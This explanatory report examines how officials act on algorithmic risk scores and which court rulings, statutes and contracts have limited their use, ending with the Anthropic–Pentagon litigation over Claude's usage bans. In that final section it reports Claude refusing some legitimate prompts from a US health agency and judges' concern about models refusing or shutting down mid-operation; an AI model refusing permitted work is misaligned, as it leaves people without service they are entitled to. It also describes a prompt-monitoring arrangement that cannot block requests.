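Fear of blame pushes officials towards acting on high scores. A chief inspector told Marciniak of worrying that, after a serious crime, someone would point to the high score and ask, "Why didn't you do it?", a question nobody asks about a low score. Ignoring a warning before a murder can end an officer's career, while investigating a harmless person usually wastes only an afternoon. The same reasoning may explain why judges so often reject recommendations to release people, since a released defendant's new crime makes the news, but nobody can see that a detained person would have behaved well if released. It also fits the way ICE officers treated their software. However, none of these studies tested the explanation by varying the blame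 while holding everything else constant.

Access to other evidence best explains the contrast between the online volunteers and the call workers. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought a key reason for the workers' success was that they could still open the original records, which had the correct information where the software had misread it as zero. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers doubted whether new recruits would do as well. According to research that Green cites, London officers judging alerts from live face recognition cameras thought the matches were correct three times as often as they were. Like witnesses at a photo lineup, they were mostly comparing faces that software had already found similar.

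Allegheny's screen showed workers only a number, without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that listing those facts might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they need not open the original records. A summary written by a language model would increase the risk that workers skip the records, because a fluent account of a case is easier to mistake for a substitute than a score of 17. None of these studies tested such summaries.

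Trust only partly explains whether people use a score. Several Pennsylvania judges favored risk scores in general but ignored the one they were given because they found nothing useful in it. Trust did matter in Bristol, where staff lost faith in the models after seeing their errors. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a workshop at which 30 police officers, community representatives and academics assessed 13 police uses of AI. All four groups that rated individual risk prediction called it unacceptable. But opinions given in a workshop are weak evidence of how people will act when a tool flags a named person. Marciniak's chief inspector had misgivings about the scores but felt unable to ignore them.

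Staff sometimes resist a score because of what it reveals about them. Pruss cites research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin on police and courts, which found the strongest resistance where managers also used the software to monitor employees. This monitoring was itself function creep, and it made staff less willing to use the tool on the public.

### Laboratory tasks and real decisions

Experiments can assign scores at random and so show that a score changed people's answers, but they don't reproduce the conditions officials work under. Green and Chen's volunteers spent an average of 20 minutes on the task, earned more for accurate estimates, and never had to face the person they were judging. Officials may spend years with the same software, see it fail, and answer to managers who reward arrests, savings or the absence of scandal.

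The laboratory experiments also leave out the people subject to the decision. In practice these people may protest, produce documents or hire a lawyer, as Robert Dillon did after his arrest in Florida. A reviewer who listens to them can get information that corrects errors and that the profiles in online experiments lack. Someone approving an air strike from a list, as Israeli officers described doing with Lavender, has less of this information than a call worker in Pittsburgh, so the experiments are probably a better guide to that kind of work.

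Experiments hold a score's purpose constant, so they cannot test function creep. In Bristol, the police decided to rebuild the models for a larger area using worse data. Council workers who distrusted the results could stop reading them, but they had no say over who else received them. A careful reviewer can save one family from a mistaken investigation and still have no influence over how the list is used next.

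Researchers can run randomised trials with real experts when the stakes are lower. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions. It would be unethical to deliberately show child protection workers false scores about real families, which is why the fault in Allegheny was so informative. An agency could run a similar test by giving its staff closed case files, some with deliberately wrong scores, and counting how many errors they caught under their normal workload. It could repeat the test each year and whenever a new team gained access to the scores.

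Green proposes that before an agency can adopt such software, it must publicly present evidence of this kind that its form of human oversight works, and win approval in a democratic review. If the staff failed the test, the agency could not use the software for that decision, even with a person checking it.

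## Judgments and statutes: which legal limits on use held

A council worker who distrusts a list can choose not to read it, but only a court or legislature can forbid the agency to compile or share it. Such a limit works only if someone can enforce it and the agency then changes its practice. When a court strikes down a law, the government that lost the case also writes the replacement.

### The German test for reusing police data

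In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis program from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The program joined police databases that officers had searched one at a time, and added telephone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. Hesse's parliament passed a law authorising it in 2018, after the police had started using it. Hamburg copied the law in 2019 but never applied it. By December 2022, 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

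Eleven people challenged the two laws and largely won in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), which starts from Germany's existing rules on purpose limitation. A police authority may reuse data it has collected for the same task and to protect the same interests, and it may treat the data as a lead without any new suspicion. Any other use, including any use by another authority, changes the purpose and needs its own legal basis. It is allowed only if the police could lawfully collect the data again for the new purpose by equally intrusive means, and if the data contain something specific to investigate.

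Suppose police tap a gang's phones to prevent a bombing. The same unit may later search the recordings for leads on another bombing. A murder squad in another force may use them if they contain something specific about a planned murder, because a planned murder could also justify a phone tap. A benefits office may not use them to find people with undeclared jobs, because undeclared work could not justify a tap. The rules are stricter for recordings from bugged homes and data from hacked computers, which police may reuse only if there is a new and sufficiently serious danger.

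The judges thought these rules were no longer enough on their own. The rules date from when people read the files, and the work this took limited how much the police could find out. Automated analysis removes that limit and can produce profiles of a person's movements and relationships, and new suspicions, that no officer could have worked out by hand. It therefore needs its own justification, which must be stronger the more intrusive the analysis is.

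| What the law lets the police do | What must justify it |
|---|---|
| Search broad data with few limits on method, or build profiles of individuals | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty, the security of the state or something of similar weight |
| Search limited data by limited methods | Either an identifiable danger to something less weighty, or a lower level of danger to something as weighty as life |
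| Find only what officers could have found by hand, more slowly, or look only for dangerous places | The ordinary rules on reuse |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts that point to a kind of incident, a foreseeable period and particular people. A tip that two named men plan to attack a railway station next month would qualify, but an officer's general experience that men with certain records often turn to robbery would not.

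Legislators can move a power down this scale by leaving out data about witnesses and victims, requiring officers to add files by hand, or making every search start from a known fact. Searches for statistical anomalies and software that rates how dangerous a person is move it up. The judges also considered an analysis more intrusive if its false positives make the police more likely to investigate people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. A law that allows analysis before any danger is identifiable must explicitly exclude self-learning systems.

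Hesse and Hamburg had set almost no limits on data or methods, yet they let police run analyses as a precaution against future crimes, even when there was no identifiable danger. The Court declared Hamburg's clause void. It let Hesse keep using its clause until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. Police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes threatening lives or the state would follow. They had to justify each analysis in writing and could not use data from phone taps, undercover officers or similar sources.

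The Court did not decide whether Hesse's rules on oversight were adequate, because the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail. It noted that people rarely learn that police have analysed their data, so individual lawsuits cannot gradually correct the rules. To compensate, authorities must write down and publish their criteria so that data protection officers can check them.

### The next round of German laws

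The Court has seldom banned a police tool outright. In almost three dozen earlier decisions on the data powers of security agencies, it required changes to the law but left the tool in place, according to Bäuerle's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026). German governments also took the 2023 ruling as a demand to fix the law. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, promised a legal basis for the state's own analysis system (Euro Security, *Herrmann*, 2023). Bäuerle describes a wave of new laws across the states and at federal level.

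Many of these laws may not meet the Court's test. The judges explained at length how legislators could make analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which data to include, and Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, do not understand why legislators have made so little use of these options. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects that police merge the records of suspects, victims and witnesses into a permanent pool before any search takes place, and that the new laws set no time limit for keeping them there. According to summaries on the tag page *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* of netzpolitik.org, a news site that campaigns for digital rights, a committee in Saxony-Anhalt passed a bill unchanged after experts criticised it for disregarding the ruling. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the state's data protection commissioner doubts that the law is constitutional.

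Opponents of Hesse's revised law have gone back to court. Singelnstein's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2024) challenges it on behalf of six complainants. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, complains that the law does not require any data protection officer to monitor the analyses regularly. The group has also brought a case against Bavaria, *Verfassungsbeschwerde Art. 61a BayPAG* (2025). In *Normenkontrollantrag* (2025), the Green party in Hesse's parliament asks the state's constitutional court to review Hesse's law. The courts have yet to rule on these arguments.

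Of the 14,000 annual uses of hessenDATA before the ruling, about 12,000 relied on the clause that the Court rejected and 2,000 on a separate clause for averting dangers, which it left in force. If police had stopped the first kind of analysis, the total would have fallen by 86%. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), a hackers' association's submission to the new case, cites press research that puts current use at about 15,000 a year. The press may have counted differently from the ministry. If the figures are comparable, either officers now have stronger grounds for about as many searches, or the revised law lets them continue on grounds much like the old ones. A sample of the written justifications would show which explanation is right.

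The federal government wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Köver's *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (netzpolitik.org, 2026) covers a parliamentary hearing in September 2026 at which almost all the experts except those from the police asked for changes, and some wanted parliament to drop the plans. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor, thought data analysis was probably the most powerful instrument German legislators had considered in 25 years. Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, praised wording that leaves the choice of technology open. Officials have good practical reasons to want that, but the same kind of openness made Hesse's first law fail. On 20 October the powers were still only planned (Deutscher Bundestag, *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, 2026).

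The ruling has therefore held as a standard for what parliaments must write into law, and anyone affected can use it to challenge a new statute. There is little sign so far that it has reduced use of the software.

### SCHUFA: a score as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is aimed more directly at the move from lead to ground for action. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards. Agencies and companies can easily answer such a rule by saying that the software only advises and somebody else decides.

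SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had worked out her score. It explained the general method but kept the weighting of the factors secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that argument less useful in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

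The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, while the credit agency that could explain it claimed to have decided nothing. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depended heavily on the German court's description of lending practice, in which a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

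The same reasoning could apply to a welfare agency that buys or borrows a risk score and nearly always follows it. If so, the agency that produced the score could not avoid responsibility by calling it a lead. Police work comes under a separate EU directive with a similar rule, so the ruling does not bind detectives directly. Applying the ruling also requires proof of how heavily people rely on a score, and the organisation using the score holds the records.

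SCHUFA used this weakness at once, responding that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive. In early 2024 the German government proposed a new law on scoring that would have banned the use of addresses, among other things, but the bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed. People gained a stronger argument in court, and in 2025 the same Court added that they must receive an intelligible explanation of how an automated assessment used their data. But a lender can comply with the rule by having an employee approve each refusal, and an outsider will struggle to prove that the employee never disagrees with the score.

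### Human review of air passengers

In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the EU's air passenger scheme, in which five out of six people picked out by the automated analysis are false matches. In *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres*, brought by a Belgian human rights group, the Court upheld the directive behind the scheme but read so many limits into it that one commentary is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*.

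The CJEU limited powers over air passenger data to what is strictly necessary, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). A person must review every match individually, using objective criteria clear and precise enough to check whether the match is valid. The police may not take a harmful decision on the automated result alone, and passengers must be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court. Member states may not use self-learning systems that change the search criteria without human involvement. They may keep most passengers' data for only six months instead of five years, and they may not cover every flight within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat.

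This is stricter than a general promise of human oversight, because the reviewer has to apply written criteria that a judge could later examine. But it includes no guidance on how to recognise the innocent five. If the file contains little more than the booking data that produced the match, even a careful reviewer may have nothing to check the match against.

National governments were slow to comply. The Belgian Constitutional Court, which had referred the questions to the EU Court of Justice, struck down parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. In March 2025, almost three years after the EU court's ruling, the EU's data protection authorities were still issuing joint guidance on how member states should adapt their laws and practice. The limits are binding and any national court can apply them, but a traveller whom officers question for an hour and then release has little reason to sue.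 Country-by-country figures on how many matches reviewers reject would show whether the review has any effect.

### SyRI and its successors

The Dutch system SyRI combined data from tax, benefits, housing and other agencies to flag people who might be committing fraud. Municipalities applied it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. A flag led to a risk report, which could trigger an investigation. Civil society groups, the trade union federation FNV and two well-known writers took the state to court over it.

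The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) found that the SyRI law breached Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges could not check its claim that SyRI only compared data. People named in a risk report were not automatically told about it. The judges held that a report significantly affected a person's private life even though officials still had to investigate.

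The judgment removed the legal basis for the whole SyRI system, so the agencies had nothing left to adjust. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. London's gangs matrix, by contrast, stayed in use for more than five years after a regulator issued an enforcement notice.

Similar profiling continued under other names. In 2022 journalists at Lighthouse Reports found that Dutch agencies had kept using a slightly altered version of the method in some neighbourhoods. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile until 2023 to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from home. The profile relied on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. The government later apologised for indirect discrimination and set aside €61 million for repayments. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law that lets partnerships of public bodies, in some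 cases with banks, pool and analyse personal data to fight crime. The Dutch data protection authority had advised against the law, which opponents call "Super SyRI".

Parliament debated the new law openly, as it had not done with SyRI, and this at least meets Koops's demand for acknowledgement. It never held such a debate on DUO's profile. A judgment against one statute does not apply to an agency that profiles people under its general powers, and someone has to discover the profile before anyone can challenge it.

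### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, regulates AI systems as products and binds the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them. Three of its rules directly concern the use of an investigative lead as a ground for action.

| Rule | What it forbids | Main exception or gap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction (Article 5) | Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits | AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime | In force since February 2025 |
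| Face searches of recorded images (Article 26) | Police decisions that harm someone legally and rest solely on the search result | Police may add weak evidence | Postponed |
| Two-person check (Article 14) | Acting on a remote biometric match unless two competent people have separately confirmed it | National or EU law may exempt police, border and asylum authorities | Postponed |

The last two rules belong to the Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 Parliament and Council negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing. On that timetable, police forces do not yet have to follow either rule. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems they already had in use. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des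 Polizeirechts*, writes that police analysis tools usually count as high-risk already, but that classification has few consequences until the requirements apply.

The ban on crime prediction is the strongest of the three because it forbids the system as well as the decision. But if a European force copied the first version of Chicago's list, which scored people by their links to homicide victims, the ban would not apply, because that score predicted who would be killed. This would be true even if detectives then used the score to look for people who shoot others. A force that scored people as likely offenders would come much closer to the ban. But the ban's reach depends on the word "solely", and the force would probably argue that analysts review the ranking and add their own intelligence. Courts could then look, as the Court of Justice did in SCHUFA, at how much the result depends on the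 score in practice. The ban generally does not cover predictions about places rather than people, and the Act does not cover military or national security uses.

The two-person check has a statistical weakness as well as a legal one. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms a lookalike half the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm it a quarter of the time. But both are comparing the same two faces, which the software selected because they are similar. They will therefore often make the same mistake, and both could confirm the lookalike close to half the time. A second person helps more if they have different information, such as where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

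A dispute in Germany shows how a ban on one activity can push an agency towards a supplier. The Act's ban on building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet is in force, but the federal bills would let police search the internet for a face. Link told the September hearing that using outside companies such as the face search engine PimEyes has the advantage that the authorities need not collect and store the pictures themselves, which the Act forbids. Köver objects that these companies break the same rule. An expert opinion for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the Bundestag's research service both concluded that searching the internet for a face is impossible without a database.

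Regulators enforce the Act, and the people affected can complain to them. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, but each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined. A supplier may therefore face a larger fine for a breach than the police force that uses its product.

### Loomis: written warnings

American courts have tried a much milder remedy. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. His pre-sentence report contained scores from COMPAS, a commercial assessment tool that rated him high risk on every scale. The judge mentioned the scores, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its method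 secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Every report that contains the scores must also warn judges that:

- the company keeps the method secret
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin
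- some studies have raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders too high
- such tools need constant monitoring and updating
- the state's corrections department, not the courts, was the intended user, for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole.

The last warning describes function creep, and the court permitted such use on condition that judges know about it. The warnings may remind judges to be cautious, but they don't help them correct a score. A judge who reads that the tool may rate Black defendants too high cannot tell from this whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

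The limit is also almost impossible to enforce, because a judge can write that the score only confirmed other reasons for the sentence, and an appeal court cannot test that statement. The trial judge in Loomis's case said the sentence would have been the same without the score. Pennsylvania's commission did more to limit the use of its score by hiding the number than Wisconsin did by explaining the flaws in the score its courts used.

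### American laws on face recognition

State laws on face recognition are more specific, because they deal with what a match may prove.

| State | Year passed | Rule on matches |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 2020 | A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause |
| Maine | 2021 | Police need probable cause that the unknown person committed a serious crime before they search; a match alone does not establish probable cause |
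| Virginia | 2022 | A warrant application may not use a match to establish probable cause |
| Maryland | 2024 | A match needs the support of independently obtained evidence, and prosecutors must tell the defence about the search |

Under Washington's rule, an officer can still back up a match with a photo lineup that repeats the software's mistake, the weakness that the wrongful arrests exposed. Maryland's requirement of "independently obtained" evidence is closer to Detroit's settlement. Virginia's rule is the strictest as written, but it may keep the judge who signs the warrant from learning of the face search, much as the "lead only" rule can keep defendants from learning of it. Maryland's duty of disclosure deals with that problem better, though only after the arrest. Defendants can enforce all four rules by asking a judge to exclude evidence, if they know that police ran a search. The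 federal ruling in Osorio's favour may give people elsewhere a similar argument, but so far it binds only the parties to that case.

Some cities went further and banned the technology, starting with San Francisco in 2019. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had since asked outside agencies to run at least five searches, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. If the reporters found most of the searches, the bans have mostly worked, because there were so few over several years.

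New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022, allowing searches for suspects in violent crimes and requiring reports to the city council. From 2023, according to a *Washington Post* investigation published in 2025, a private non-profit called Project NOLA scanned passers-by with its own network of cameras and sent alerts to officers' phones when a face matched its watchlist. Officers made arrests after these alerts, and the city council received no reports of them. The police chief suspended the alerts in April 2025, after the newspaper had begun asking questions. The ordinance regulated the police's own searches, but the alerts came from a system the city neither owned nor controlled.

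City councils can also reverse a ban when crime rises, as New Orleans's did. In 2021 Virginia all but banned local police from using face recognition, but a year later it passed the more permissive law in the table. Legislative limits therefore last only while a majority supports them, although loosening one by open vote is not function creep.

### What strict limits cost the police

Police object that such limits leave crimes unsolved. After the German ruling, Dirk Peglow, head of a detectives' association, urged the states to legislate quickly, saying that officers fighting criminal networks were working as they had 20 years earlier. Alexander Poitz of the police union GdP told the 2026 hearing that the federal bill would let the authorities use sensitive data only for a specific reason and under certain conditions.

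Hesse's best example was the National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007 while police forces across Germany failed to connect the killings. The state argued that separate databases, each with its own users and purpose limits, hide warning signs of such crimes. The Constitutional Court accepted that automated analysis can find information that less intrusive methods would not find as effectively. But the example is weaker than it looks, because investigators spent years suspecting the victims' families and acquaintances of involvement in crime, and software that searched for links to organised crime might well have reinforced that error.

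The most systematic evidence is a comparison of 268 US cities between 1997 and 2020 by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues. It found that homicide and other serious violence fell after police adopted face recognition, relative to cities that had not. Cities do not adopt the software at random, however, and police forces that buy it may also acquire other tools or change their methods in the same years. Even if the whole effect is real, it is an argument against banning searches. It does not show that police would lose anything by having to find independent evidence before an arrest, since in many of these cities a match was presumably, as a matter of official policy, only a lead.

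What police lose under a limit therefore depends on what it forbids. A ban on searching removes leads, some of which would have solved crimes. A rule on what police must have before they act delays them while they check, and sometimes a suspect escapes in the meantime. From the ruling in February 2023 until the revised law took effect that July, Hesse's police worked under the Court's strict interim conditions. The ministry could measure the effect by counting the analyses that officers had to abandon in those months and tracing which of the crimes those analyses were meant to prevent took place.

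## Contracts and usage policies: how AI companies limit government use

German judges could restrict how police in Hesse used Palantir's software because the police must obey the constitution. A company that supplies an agency can also impose limits by contract, even where the law sets none.

These limits matter especially for large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chicago's Strategic Subject List could do little except rank people, but an agency that uses a language model to translate letters can also use it to pick out suspicious benefit claims, without a new purchase or new software.

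### What a supplier can control

An AI company can limit a customer in five ways. It can write bans into the contract, usually by reference to its usage policy. It can decide who gets an account and close accounts. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor requests for signs of misuse, and withdraw the service altogether.

All five work when the company runs the model itself and the customer reaches it over the internet. But governments often get models in other ways. They may buy through a reseller, such as a defence contractor that builds the model into its own product, or install the model on a classified network. They may also download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when a company publishes them.

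| Lever | Company's own service | Reseller | Classified network | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Binding, and the company can look for breaches | Depend on the reseller passing them on | Binding, but the company cannot see breaches | A licence only |
| Account control | Yes | Mostly the reseller's | No | No |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes, as delivered | Until the customer trains them away |
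| Monitoring | Yes | Depends on the reseller | By the customer only | No |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Needs the reseller's help | Only by withholding the next version | No |

The best public evidence on usage limits in classified networks comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are mostly undisputed. The department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. Once Anthropic hands the model over, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit".

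A model's refusals apply wherever it is used, but they are imprecise. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its contractors to fix this. A model also has only the request to go on. If an official asks it to summarise a man's file, it has no way to distinguish a summary meant for an analyst from one meant for patrol officers.

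### Anthropic's two bans

Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under these terms without recorded complaint, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

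That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to put similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for limiting Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare and in surveillance. He said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic held that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". Germany's Constitutional Court had reasoned similarly about police data analysis.

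The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law already limit the armed forces, and that a company should not add its own limits. Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "veto power". The department also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to telephone them in real time for an exception to either ban. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept that. Lin, the judge in the case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

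On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. As Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, Hegseth had invoked two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

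### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Section 3252, the statute before her, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

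The technical argument also failed. Michael warned in a four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. The government could not show how, and later dropped the claim, arguing instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that any software supplier could pose the same risk.

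She found that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government's conduct was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security, and on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

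The Pentagon also failed to follow the required procedure. The law required it to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered, but its letters did not discuss any. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

The government's best argument was that the court should defer to it, because judges know little about military software and the department need not wait for sabotage before it acts. Lin accepted that national security judgements deserve deference but found nothing in the record to defer to. She rejected one claim against the government, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

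### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

Four weeks later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read that law to cover the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

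The case depended on the meanings of "manipulate" and "deny". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, sets out the definitions the majority used. To manipulate is to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and to deny is to decline to grant or allow. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse a task manipulates the model to deny a function, even if its intentions are good. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

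Katsas also responded to the argument that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model once it is installed. He wrote that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models forever and that Anthropic shapes each new one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority considered it reasonable to exclude Claude entirely because the alternative was to examine every use of it by every main contractor.

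This argument is stronger than the one Lin rejected because it doesn't depend on anyone committing sabotage. Models do refuse legitimate work, as the health agency found. But excluding a supplier may not solve the problem, since the replacement will also be a trained model that may refuse requests or fail without warning. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, a description that applies to every supplier's models.

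In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it in the statute, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She would have limited it to deliberate, deceptive subversion. She also described the choice facing any company that replaced Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

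Her warning matters for every use restriction, not only the two bans. If declining to allow a use is enough to "deny" a function, the definition could cover almost any limit that a supplier is willing and able to enforce. A restriction that exists only on paper would then be safer for the supplier than one built into the model. The secretary must still find a national security risk, which gives suppliers some protection, but judges are reluctant to question such findings.

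### Refusal or criticism

| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the statute cover? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is openly enforcing contract terms a supply-chain risk? | No | It can be |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic need notice beforehand? | Yes | No, given the urgency |

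The different statutes explain the first two rows. The appeals court wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. In the last two rows, the judges drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events, which the difference in statutes does not explain.

Katsas's account of the motive, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relies on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and in January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies. The Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only after the company refused the contract term. Lin also relied on timing, pointing out that the two bans had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public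 statement.

The dates cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism provoked the Pentagon, because the final refusal and the public criticism appeared in the same document. Katsas's evidence suggests that criticism alone was not enough, and Lin's suggests that the bans alone were not enough either. The judges also assigned the burden of proof differently. Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism, while the appeals court found no causal link between the criticism and the government's action.

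A contract dispute could easily lead the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems, which is the measure the appeals court was reviewing. It does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the army could not use it for accounting. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's explanation fits these wider measures much better.

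### What the bans achieved

Neither court made the Pentagon accept the two bans. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). In June a presidential memorandum also required suppliers to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. This limits every supplier's ability to withdraw its model, including suppliers that never argued with the Pentagon.

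On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The company had failed to get the designation suspended in April, when the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs in wartime.

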